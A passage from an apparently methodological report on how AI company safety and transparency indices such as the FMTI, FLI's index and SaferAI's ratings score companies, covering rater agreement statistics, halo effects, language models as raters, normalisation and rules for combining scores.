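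The method also needs a clear distinction between "no" and "unknown", which Mushkani's paper does not make consistently. Its general rubric gives a zero when there is no verifiable document, whereas its formulas treat missing evidence as unknown. One coder could therefore record missing evidence as zero and another as unknown, which would change the known-only score but not the evidence score.

Mushkani recommends that researchers who compare companies report the known-only score together with the full range and the coverage, and that buyers use the evidence score and set minimum levels for each pillar and for coverage. This suits buyers because they can ask a supplier for the missing documents before signing a contract.

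## Agreement among the people and models that assign scores

Raters who read the same evidence about a company may still score it differently. Index makers can measure how often this happens by having at least two raters score the same cases independently. The right statistic depends on whether the raters answer yes-or-no questions, give ordered grades, or sit on a panel whose grades the index averages.

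### Four ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can make raters look more reliable than they are when agreement is easy to reach. If hardly any company discloses its water use, two raters who write "no" every time without reading anything will agree on every company.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, and $p_e$ the agreement that would arise by chance if each rater awarded the same number of points as before but at random. Then

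$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It suits two raters scoring yes-or-no items but not letter grades, because it treats every mismatch alike, so a B against a B- counts as much as an A against an F.

Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of a disagreement into account:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, regardless of case. The analyst chooses the measure of disagreement, which for numerical grades is usually the squared difference. Suppose one reviewer gives four companies B, C, D and F, and another gives them B-, C+, D+ and D-. They never give the same grade, so percentage agreement and kappa are both zero. But on the American scale their grades differ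 by only 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, so $D_o$ is 0.19, while $D_e$ is 2.18. Alpha is therefore 0.91, which much better reflects how closely the two reviewers agree. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

When an index publishes a panel's average, readers need to know how reliable the average is, and the intraclass correlation answers that question. It splits the variation in grades into three parts: real differences among companies ($\sigma_c^2$), differences in strictness among raters ($\sigma_r^2$), and everything else, such as one rater's particular view of one company ($\sigma_e^2$). For the average of $k$ raters,

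$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2)/k}$$

If the three variances are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.27, a single rater's grades have a reliability of 0.64, the average of three raters 0.84, and the average of seven 0.93. Reliability also depends on how much the companies differ. If they were so similar that $\sigma_c^2$ was only 0.04, the average of the same seven raters would have a reliability of 0.44. A panel can therefore separate the best companies from the worst very reliably but still be unable to rank those in the middle.

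### Kappa in three editions of the FMTI

For each edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), two members of the research team independently scored every company yes or no on every indicator. In 2023 they agreed on 852 of 1,000 decisions, and Stanford CRFM reported a kappa of 0.67, which is commonly called "substantial" agreement.

Readers can nearly reproduce that figure. The average score in 2023 was 37 out of 100, so suppose each rater said yes 37% of the time. By chance they would both say yes on 0.37 × 0.37 = 13.7% of items and both say no on 0.63 × 0.63 = 39.7%, which makes $p_e$ 53.4%. Then

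$$\kappa=\frac{0.852-0.534}{1-0.534}=0.68$$

The published 0.67 is consistent with each rater saying yes about 34% of the time. That rate is plausible because the final average also includes points that one rater had overlooked and points that companies regained by contesting their scores.

For the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an agreement rate of 85.3%, and Wan and colleagues report 89.4% for 2025. Neither reports kappa, but it can be estimated with the same method. The 2025 estimate has to use the share of points awarded before the companies replied. Their replies raised scores by 9.71 points on average, so the average initial score must have been about 31, rather than the final 41.

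| Edition | Disagreements | Agreement | Share of points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 148 of 1,000 | 85.2% | 37% (final) | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 206 of 1,400 | 85.3% | 58% (final) | 0.70 (estimated) |
| 2025 | 138 of 1,300 | 89.4% | 31% (initial) | 0.75 (estimated) |

Agreement among raters improved in 2025, perhaps partly because the indicators had become easier to score consistently. Wan and colleagues had rewritten them with tighter definitions and left only nine of the hundred unchanged.

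Kappa changes with the share of points even when raters disagree equally often. With agreement fixed at the 2025 rate:

| Share of points awarded | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 31% | 57% | 0.75 |
| 14% | 76% | 0.56 |
| 10% (or 90%) | 82% | 0.41 |

Raters who made the usual number of mistakes on xAI, which ended with 14 points, would have a much lower kappa for that company than for a company with a mid-range score. Some statisticians regard this as a defect of kappa, but it can be defended, since a rater who has only 14 points to find and disagrees with a colleague about ten items isn't locating those points very well. Kappas from indices with very different average scores are not comparable. An index maker can avoid the dispute by publishing four counts, from which anyone can compute any agreement statistic: the items both raters marked yes, the items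 both marked no, and each of the two kinds of mismatch.

### From disagreements on items to differences in the total

Readers see totals, and disagreements on single items partly cancel when the index adds them up. In 2025 the two raters disagreed on an average of 10.6 items per company. If each disagreement was equally likely to favour either rater, and independent of the others, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of

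$$\sqrt{100\times 0.106}\approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

If one rater was always stricter, no disagreements cancel out and the totals differ by the full 10.6 points. If one rater was stricter in 80% of the disagreements, the average difference is about 6 points. The agreement rate is 89.4% in all three cases, so readers can't use it to work out which one applies. They could if the two kinds of mismatch were counted separately.

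If the same strict rater scores every company, all the totals fall together and the ranking stays the same, but the scores become misleading as absolute levels and hard to compare with next year's. Random disagreement between raters can change the ranking. If the FMTI published the average of its two raters' initial totals, two equally transparent companies would typically end up about 2 points apart by chance. The average gap between neighbours is only about 3 points among the seven companies in the middle of the 2025 table, which scored between 26 and 46. IBM's lead at the top, with a score of 95, is far too large for random disagreement to explain.

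### Settling disagreements by discussion

The FMTI's scorers discuss each disagreement and agree on a score, rather than averaging their scores. This works well for one of the two main causes of disagreement that Stanford CRFM found in 2023: if one researcher has overlooked a document, the other can point to it. The remaining disagreements mostly concerned fine points of interpretation. Discussing these produces a ruling that the team can apply to every company, but it doesn't show that other people would have ruled the same way. Two colleagues who helped write the indicators probably agree more often than two strangers would. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* raised the possibility of using scorers from outside the team for this reason, but in 2025 both scorers were still team members.

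Discussion also can't correct an error that both raters made, because nothing brings it to their attention. The companies' replies give some idea of how much such errors matter. In 2023 eight companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained only 1.25 points. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points, about three times the typical random difference between the two raters. AI21 Labs gained 19. Not all of this was rater error, since some companies supplied better information than the raters had. Still, scores moved this far even though the raters' agreement rate before the replies was near 90%. The replies also correct errors mostly in one direction, because a company has no reason to report a point it didn't deserve.

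Finally, a consensus score doesn't show how much the raters disagreed before they settled on it, or whether the better argument or the more senior researcher won. A Delphi study keeps more of this information. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends this method as one way to grade companies' safety policies from A to F. Participants first grade alone, then explain their reasons to each other in a workshop, and afterwards may revise their grades. An organiser who keeps both rounds of grades can see how much the discussion changed them and how much disagreement remained. Alaga and colleagues expect some disagreement to remain, because many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and graders may struggle to tell six quality levels apart.

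### FLI's confidential panel and SaferAI's published reasoning

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets reviewers grade the domains they know best and choose what to emphasize, which favours expertise over consistency. A checklist would make the grades more uniform, but a polished document might then earn the same credit as an effective safeguard. FLI acknowledges an "inherent tension" between giving reviewers this discretion and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

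FLI doesn't explain why it keeps individual grades confidential. One likely reason is that academics and advocates can grade more frankly if the companies, some of which fund or collaborate with people in their field, can't see who gave them an F. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from computing any of the four statistics. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic's B- for safety frameworks came from reviewers who all gave it a B-, or from some who gave it an A and others who gave it a D.

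Whether reviewers' errors are independent matters most when the gap between two companies is small. Suppose that four reviewers grade each domain, and that each reviewer's grade for a company typically differs by 0.5 from the grade a very large panel would give. If these errors are independent, averaging reduces them to 0.25 for each domain and 0.10 across six domains, and the gap between two companies has an error of about 0.14. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would then probably be real. But if the same four people graded every domain and each let a general opinion of the company influence all six grades, averaging across domains wouldn't reduce the errors. The gap would then have an error of 0.35, which is larger than OpenAI's lead.

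A change of panel can also affect scores. Robert Trager joined for the summer 2026 edition. If a newcomer joins four reviewers in three of the six domains and grades one step (0.3) lower than they do, every company's total falls by 0.03. OpenAI's total fell by the same amount when its grade went from a C+ to a C. Nothing suggests that Trager was stricter than the others, but FLI's published grades can't rule it out.

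FLI could fix much of this without naming the reviewers. It could publish an intraclass correlation for each domain, or the spread between the highest and lowest grade. It could also report how reviewers who served on both panels changed their grades, to separate changes in the companies from changes in the panel.

SaferAI instead had one researcher score all twelve companies on risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another score them on governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency across companies, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. Using a single scorer per dimension holds every company to the same standard and halves the work of initial scoring, a considerable reduction for a team that wrote over 100,000 words of rationale and suggestions. Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between "partially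 addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and their main answer is that readers can check the published reasoning.

Having a reviewer check each score and its justification is a strong safeguard against a bad score, but it doesn't measure reliability. A reviewer who sees a score of 50% with a sensible justification will tend to accept it, even if they would have given 25% without seeing the first score. By a rough calculation, if a second, independent scorer differed by 25 percentage points on a fifth of the 65 criteria, an equally weighted total would shift by about 1.4 percentage points if the differences went in random directions, and by 5 if they all went the same way. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, so their order may well depend on the scorer.

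A different person assigned the governance scores, which also weakens comparisons between dimensions. Stelling and colleagues note that the best provisions in the industry would earn 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, and suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. A more generous governance scorer would produce a similar gap. The medians are evidence against this explanation, because they are nearly equal, at 20% and 17%. Having two people independently score the same two or three companies would be enough to settle the question.

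### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of something influences the scores they give its separate qualities. A confident presenter might get high marks for accuracy, security and documentation from an audience that has only learned how well they present. The index then mostly counts one impression several times, although it appears to combine separate pieces of evidence.

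Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, looked for the effect in their own data. A panel at a global bank had watched demonstrations of ten platforms for building AI agents and scored each from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, such as memory, planning and support for open protocols. The test uses Cronbach's alpha, which, despite its name, is not a relative of Krippendorff's and compares items instead of raters. With $m$ dimensions,

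$$\alpha_C=\frac{m}{m-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of the dimensions' variances}}{\text{variance of the total}}\right)$$

Cronbach's alpha would be 0 if the dimensions were unrelated, because the variance of the total would then equal the sum of their variances. In the bank's data, the nine variances add up to 26 but the total has a variance of 198, which gives an alpha of 0.98. The total varies this much because platforms that scored well on one dimension scored well on nearly all of them. Questionnaire designers usually welcome such a high value, but Ali and colleagues treat it as a warning because a platform's memory and its protocol support are different pieces of engineering. They also found that eight of the nine dimensions correlated with the total at 0.93 or more, and conclude that the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

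The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Good vendors may be good at most things, and the ten platforms fell into one strong group and two weak groups, which raises every correlation. Among the five strong platforms, memory scores are almost unrelated to the total. The panel also separated ease of use from the other qualities, with a correlation of only 0.66. The raters could evidently tell some qualities apart, at least when comparing similarly rated platforms.

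Individual raters' scores might have helped to distinguish a halo effect from real quality, since a halo should vary with each rater's impressions, while real quality should look much the same to everyone. But Ali and colleagues concede that the bank did not keep these scores, so they could not calculate agreement between raters. They could only infer from the decimals in the averages that about 3 to 10 people had scored each platform (an average of 7.44, for example, fits 67 points from nine raters). They recommend keeping each rater's scores, asking for separate evidence on each dimension, and scoring the dimensions in different sessions or with different specialists.

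The same test on FLI's six published domain grades gives 0.97. FLI's use of specialists should limit any halo effect, although several reviewers may have graded more than one domain. A company with a large safety team could also well deserve similar grades in every domain. Whatever the reason for the similarity, the six grades contain much less independent information than six unrelated grades would.

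SaferAI's scores allow a slightly better check for a halo effect, because one researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. The contents of the frameworks probably explain the correlations better than a halo effect does. Two correlations do suggest a halo, since risk analysis correlates at 0.91 with risk identification and at only 0.37 with governance. But risk treatment correlates at 0.75 with governance and only 0.55 with risk analysis, which is the reverse of what a strong halo would produce.

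### Scoring the same thing twice

Even a single rater may not agree with their own earlier scores. The best evidence comes from computer security, where analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score the severity of software flaws. They choose a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attack needs a user's cooperation, and a formula turns these values into a number from 0 to 10 and a severity level from "none" to "critical". CVSS is thus a composite index, and because the formula is fixed, any inconsistency must come from the raters.

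*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who had used the system for an average of 6.5 years. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two flaws from the first survey, mixed with two new ones. Of this group, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down.

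The figures probably overstate the problem for CVSS as a whole. Wunder and colleagues chose two of the four flaws because people had disagreed about them in the main survey, and the other two were weaknesses that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities. But AI indices also include many borderline cases, and their raters rarely have a formula or years of practice.

How long people had used CVSS made no difference to how well they scored, but those who consulted the official documentation, or could answer questions about it correctly, did better. On the Scope metric, users split about 60 to 40 on every flaw, and one participant said that asking ten people would likely produce "10 coin tosses". Index makers should probably clarify their definitions before they look for more experienced raters.

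Organisations show the same inconsistency in daily work. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other bodies that report flaws. For 73% of these bodies, the median flaw had a different value on at least one of the eight metrics. Some bodies also gave different scores to flaws with identical descriptions, ranging from "medium" to "critical" in one example from Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues found that matters had improved since 2025 and that some differences were justified.

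*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, reports better agreement. One rater scored the threats with an extension of CVSS for AI. Eight independent raters then filled in the same metrics for a sample of 25 threats, and their answers produced the same severity level as the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). They had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire specified which system design to assume for each threat, which removed a common source of disagreement. The percentage isn't corrected for chance, and raters can differ slightly on the metrics and still arrive at the same severity level. Even so, the result suggests that a single rater's scores can be reproducible when the instructions are precise, and that an index maker can check this with eight volunteers.

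### Language models as raters

Language models could make repeated scoring much cheaper. For the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues tested an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, on the six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent searched the same kinds of public sources as the human team, and team members then compared the two sets of findings on every indicator.

For each company, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on 8. It did best on indicators about a model's use after release, where the facts are scattered over many web pages, and worst on those about data, labour and computing power, which require reading a few documents closely. The humans' errors were mostly omissions, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and the team often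 needed expert knowledge to recognise that it was irrelevant.

This is good evidence for using agents to search, but only indirect evidence about using them to score. The test compared the evidence each side found, and people assigned the final points. Members of the same team also decided which side had found more, so there was no independent standard. The index also scored Anthropic on Claude 4. A model that gathers evidence on its own developer might favour it, which is a reason to use agents from more than one company.

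An index maker might hope to do without human raters by asking several models and trusting the scores on which they agree. Whether this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each score 20% of yes-or-no items wrongly:

| Relation between their errors | Agreement | Share of agreed scores that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 6% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 84% | 14% |
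| Identical | 100% | 20% |

As scorers' errors become more alike, their agreement rises and becomes less informative. Two versions of one model could agree on everything and be no more accurate together than either is alone. Even models from different developers were trained on much of the same text, and may give a company credit for the same confident but empty paragraph. The problem also affects human colleagues with the same training and organisations that rate countries from the same reports, but it is easy to overlook with models because collecting a hundred nearly identical opinions costs so little.

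Training a model on past human scores doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that programs trained to predict CVSS scores from one organisation's data could lose up to 40% of their accuracy on another's. Such a program may have learned how cautiously one organisation scores flaws rather than how severe they are.

A more useful check compares the model's scores with those of people who haven't seen its answers. If people independently score a random sample of 200 items, the index maker can estimate the model's agreement rate with them to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. The sample should cover every company, and the report should separately count the items where the model gave more credit than the people did and those where it gave less. This matters because a model that gives too much credit to companies with long documents could have a high agreement rate and still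 distort the ranking.

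## Common scales and rules for adding scores up

Once raters have scored every component, an index maker has to put the scores on a common scale and choose a formula to combine them into a single number. The right choices depend on what the scores mean.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale, such as letter grades, gives only an order. An A is better than a B and a B is better than a C, but the gaps between them have no defined size. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a difference of five means the same anywhere on it. The Celsius scale is an interval scale whose zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios are meaningful too. For example, a company that runs 20 safety tests runs twice as many as one that runs 10.

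An arithmetic mean requires equal steps between scores, and a geometric mean also requires a true zero, but letter grades don't guarantee either. For example, Alaga and colleagues define the six grades in their rubric for safety frameworks in words. A framework that gets an A on a criterion satisfies it fully, one that gets a C satisfies its core aspects, and one that gets an E satisfies it only minimally. Suppose one framework earns two Cs and another earns an A and an E. If an A counts as 5 and each lower grade as one less, both average 3. They tie because this numbering treats the step from minimal to core satisfaction as equal to the step from core to full. A grader who thinks the core measures prevent most of the harm would prefer the framework with two Cs.

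The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes this assumption when it averages grades on the American scale, where raising a domain from F to D counts as much as raising it from B to A. The assumption has little effect on the ranking. If each company's six domain letters are sorted from best to worst, the companies can be ordered so that each one's list equals or beats the next one's at every position. Any set of numbers that rises with the letters therefore produces the same order, provided that all six domains use the same numbers and count equally. This order matches the published ranking, except that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which are 0.01 apart, change places. The sizes of the gaps do depend on the numbers, so the letters alone aren't enough to show that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind.

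### Min-max and z-score normalisation

Components in different units need normalising before anyone can average them. The two most common methods are min-max,

$$I_{q,c}=\frac{x_{q,c}-\min_c x_q}{\max_c x_q-\min_c x_q}$$

which gives the worst case 0 and the best case 1, and the z-score,

$$I_{q,c}=\frac{x_{q,c}-\bar{x}_q}{\sigma_q}$$

which expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. For indicators where less is better, such as days taken to report an incident, the index maker reverses the sign.

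Both methods give the same result in any unit of measurement, but simpler ones may not. The OECD handbook gives an example that divides each country's temperature and humidity by the leading country's values and averages the two. Country A's composite rises from 2003 to 2004 if temperatures are in Celsius but falls if they are in Fahrenheit. The changes are tiny, but the direction of a trend shouldn't depend on the unit. Dividing by the leader's value is safe only for variables measured on a ratio scale.

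Min-max and z-scores have a different weakness, which is that every company's score depends on which other companies are in the index. In this invented example, the index is the plain average of two indicators after min-max normalisation:

| Company | Outside safety tests | Safety staff | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| B | 6 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
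| C | 0 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 2 | 220 | – | 0.60 |

B leads A until D joins. Then A leads B, although neither one's figures have changed. Without D, the range is 10 for tests and 40 for staff, so one test counts as much as four employees. D widens the staff range to 200, so one test counts as much as 20 employees. A has four more tests than B, and B has 20 more employees than A, so A leads whenever one test counts for more than five employees. The order also reverses with z-scores, where B leads 0.69 to 0.57 before D joins and trails 0.04 to 0.43 afterwards.

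New data can have the same effect as a new company. The OECD handbook notes that if an index maker takes the minimum and maximum from all years so far, a new year may shift them, and the maker must then recompute the old scores to keep them comparable. A single outlier can also squeeze all the other scores into a narrow band. The Environmental Sustainability Index limited this by setting values beyond the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to those percentiles. Conversely, if every model scores between 96% and 98% on a safety benchmark, min-max stretches those two percentage points across the whole scale, and a trivial difference can decide the ranking.

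Fixed goalposts are the usual remedy. The index maker decides in advance which values count as 0 and 1, perhaps no tests and 20 tests, and keeps them when companies join or leave. The main AI company indices largely avoid the problem because they score companies against fixed criteria. FLI tells its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a point for each satisfactory disclosure, whatever other companies disclose. Choosing goalposts is still a value judgement and can strongly affect the result, as it did with the Human Development Index (discussed below).

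### Letter-grade cut-offs

Many index makers convert the final number back into a category, which discards information. FLI apparently rounds down, and all nine grades in its results table fit that rule. Rounding to the nearest grade would change six of them, not only Anthropic's:

| Company | Score | Grade in FLI's table | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
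| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of FLI's key findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail, by about 0.02. The evidence for a global problem would be about as strong, since a D- is still a poor grade, but FLI could no longer cite failures in all three regions.

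FLI's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives it a C. The C+ is probably a mistake. Rounding to the nearest grade doesn't account for the text, which gives both OpenAI and Anthropic a C+ in the same sentence, because rounding would produce that grade only for OpenAI. OpenAI had a C+ in the winter edition, so the grade may be left over from an earlier draft.

Rounding down is defensible in a safety index, because a grade then certifies that a company has reached a standard. But the calculation treats each reviewer's letter as an exact value, such as 2.7 for a B-. If four reviewers give a company a B- and a fifth gives it a C+, the average is 2.62 and the published letter is C+, which only one of the five chose. FLI could avoid most of these problems by stating its rule and publishing the numerical domain scores.

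### Five ways to combine components

With weights that sum to 1, the arithmetic mean is $\sum_q w_q I_q$, the geometric mean is $\prod_q I_q^{\,w_q}$ and the minimum is simply the lowest component. Index makers can also set thresholds that a case must reach, or use outranking, which compares cases in pairs, component by component. The rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow:

| Rule | Can a high score make up for a low one? |
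|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes, at the same rate everywhere on the scale |
| Geometric mean | Partly; the lower a score is, the more the others must rise, and nothing makes up for a zero |
| Minimum | No |
| Threshold | Not for a component below its threshold |
| Outranking | In its pure majority form, the size of a lead doesn't count, only who leads; some versions add a veto |

The OECD handbook compares two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on every indicator. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising one of its scores from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the other country's scores from 6 to 7 would increase that country's geometric mean by only 4%.

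da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, place the three averaging rules on one continuous scale, the generalised mean:

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_q w_q\,I_q^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. To make up for a small loss on component $j$, component $k$ has to gain

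$$\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{I_k}{I_j}\right)^{1-p}$$

times as much. Suppose a company has 0.2 for incident reporting and 0.8 for documentation, with equal weights. If its incident reporting slips by 0.001, it can restore an arithmetic mean with a gain of 0.001 in documentation. A geometric mean requires about 0.004, and the harmonic mean ($p=-1$) about 0.016. An index maker who publishes $p$ tells readers exactly how much compensation the index allows.

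Using an arithmetic mean also assumes that how much each component contributes doesn't depend on the others. The OECD handbook calls this unrealistic for ecosystems, citing experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety measures may well interact in the same way. A company that neglects either testing or learning from incidents can still find problems through the other, but a company that neglects both may face more than twice the risk of a company that neglects only one.

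Outranking needs only an ordinal scale, so it works with letter grades, but there are many ways to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. In another example from the handbook, 21 indicators rank four countries, and three sensible rules pick three different winners. Country *a* wins if the rule is to count first places, because it comes first on 8 indicators, more than any other country, though it comes last on the other 13. Country *b* wins under Borda's rule, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Country *c* wins under Condorcet's rule, because it beats each of the others on a majority of indicators. With other data, Condorcet's rule may produce no winner, as when *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*.

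### Three averages of FLI's grades

The choice of rule makes a large difference to FLI's scores. This table applies three of the rules to the six domain letters, with an F counted as 0:

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
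| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Six companies have an F for existential safety, and because an F counts as zero, that one grade makes their geometric mean zero. Meta, which has no other F, therefore ties with Mistral, which has five in total. Scoring each company by its lowest grade gives the same six companies zero and also ties Anthropic with OpenAI, although Anthropic has the better grade in four domains and the same grade in the other two.

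The zeros partly result from the American convention of counting an F as 0. If every grade were worth one point more, no company would have a geometric mean of zero, and the geometric mean would rank the companies in the same order as the arithmetic mean. The letters also exaggerate the problem, because if FLI rounds domain grades down too, an F can represent any average below 0.7. Z.ai's published score of 0.88 implies that its six domain averages add up to about 5.3. Its letter grades add up to 3.4, and rounding can have removed at most 0.9 from the three domains it passed. The averages behind its three Fs must therefore add up to about 1, so at least two of them are above zero. Even with the exact numbers, a geometric mean would be very sensitive to small differences this close to zero. Meta's would be about 0.80 if its average for existential safety were 0.1 and about 0.54 if that average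 were 0.01, a difference that no reviewer could defend.

A majority rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores the size of each lead. xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one, with a D- against an F for risk assessment and a D against a D- for safety frameworks, and they tie in the rest. Z.ai's one lead, in current harms, is a C- against an F, but it counts no more than xAI's D against a D-. The reviewers had criticised xAI over its Grok chatbot's reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material.

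### Composite scores as safety thresholds

Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that a weighted average can't serve as the minimum total score that regulators and business customers may want to require. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, which may transcribe thousands of words perfectly and still drop a minus sign, but the proof applies to any index.

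A weighted arithmetic mean can rank a system that completely fails a critical component above one that does better on it, which Lonkar calls "compensatory masking". The mean is $S=\sum_k w_k q_k$, with two or more components scaled from 0 to 1 and positive weights that sum to 1. If system A scores 0 on the critical component $j$ and 1 on all the others, then $S(A)=1-w_j$, which is above zero because the other weights are positive. If system B scores $b$ on every component, then $S(B)=b$. A therefore has the higher total whenever $0<b<1-w_j$, even though B is better on component $j$.

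On FLI's scale, a company with an F for existential safety and an A+ in the other five domains would average 3.58, a B+, and rank above a company with a B in all six.

The proof shows that masking is possible, but not that it is common. In FLI's results, the three companies with the highest totals also have the three best grades for existential safety. But a threshold also has to work for unusual companies, including one that has learned which points are easiest to earn.

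Raising the pass mark helps only if it becomes extremely high. A system with total $S$ must have at least $1-(1-S)/w_j$ on component $j$, because the other components can't exceed 1. With six equal weights, a buyer must require a total of 92% to guarantee half marks on every component. For FLI's total alone to guarantee a C for existential safety, the pass mark would have to be 3.92, nearly an A. Switching to a geometric mean doesn't solve the problem either, because only a score of exactly zero on a component is certain to count as a failure. A system with 0.05 on the critical component and 1 on five others has a geometric mean of 0.61, so it ranks above a system with 0.60 throughout.

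Lonkar recommends a separate gate for each critical component. A system qualifies only if it passes every gate, and the composite can then help to choose among those that qualify. For error rates, the gate should apply to an upper confidence limit, because a clean test record doesn't prove that errors never happen. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

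$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or more if the trials resemble one another, as near-identical prompts do. Most AI company indices have far less evidence than this on any single component, so a gate based on them would have to be rough, such as whether the company has published a safety framework at all.

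### The case for compensation

Index makers often want high scores to compensate for low ones. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues consider a fully compensatory mean defensible as a baseline for comparison and within a domain whose indicators are close substitutes. For instance, a company that pays outside experts to test its models may need a smaller bug bounty. They argue for limiting compensation between domains that can't replace one another, such as basic needs and the environment, and they base this on a stated ethical position that others may reject.

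Averaging also reduces measurement error, whereas a minimum or a set of gates magnifies it. Suppose that the panel's grade in each domain is typically off by 0.25, with independent errors, and that a company's true level is 0.2 above the pass mark in all six domains. It would fail any one gate 21% of the time and at least one of the six about 76% of the time, but it would fail a single gate on its average grade only 2.5% of the time. With the same errors, a minimum would give a company that truly deserved 2.0 in every domain a score of about 1.7 on average.

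So gates are best kept for the few components where failure is unacceptable and the evidence is good. Many people would consider failure on existential safety unacceptable, but it is probably FLI's hardest domain to grade, since the reviewers are judging plans for systems that don't exist yet. Using that grade as a gate would make the total depend heavily on the weakest evidence.

For tracking broad progress, a plain average also has the advantage that any improvement raises it. If the overall score were the lowest domain score, Meta could improve in five domains and still score zero.

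### The Human Development Index dispute

The best-known argument about compensation concerns the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990 and which combines life expectancy, education and income. Critics had long complained that the arithmetic mean let a country make up for short lives with high income. In 2010 the UNDP switched to a geometric mean, which it said answered one of the most serious criticisms of the index, that the old formula allowed perfect substitution.

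The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). Any formula implies a rate at which one component can replace another, and Ravallion worked out how much extra income would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy. The 2010 index measured life expectancy $\ell$ from a lower goalpost of 20 years, and the logarithm of income per person $y$ from a lower goalpost of \$163. With a geometric mean, the income that offsets one year is approximately

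$$\frac{y\,\ln(y/163)}{\ell-20}$$

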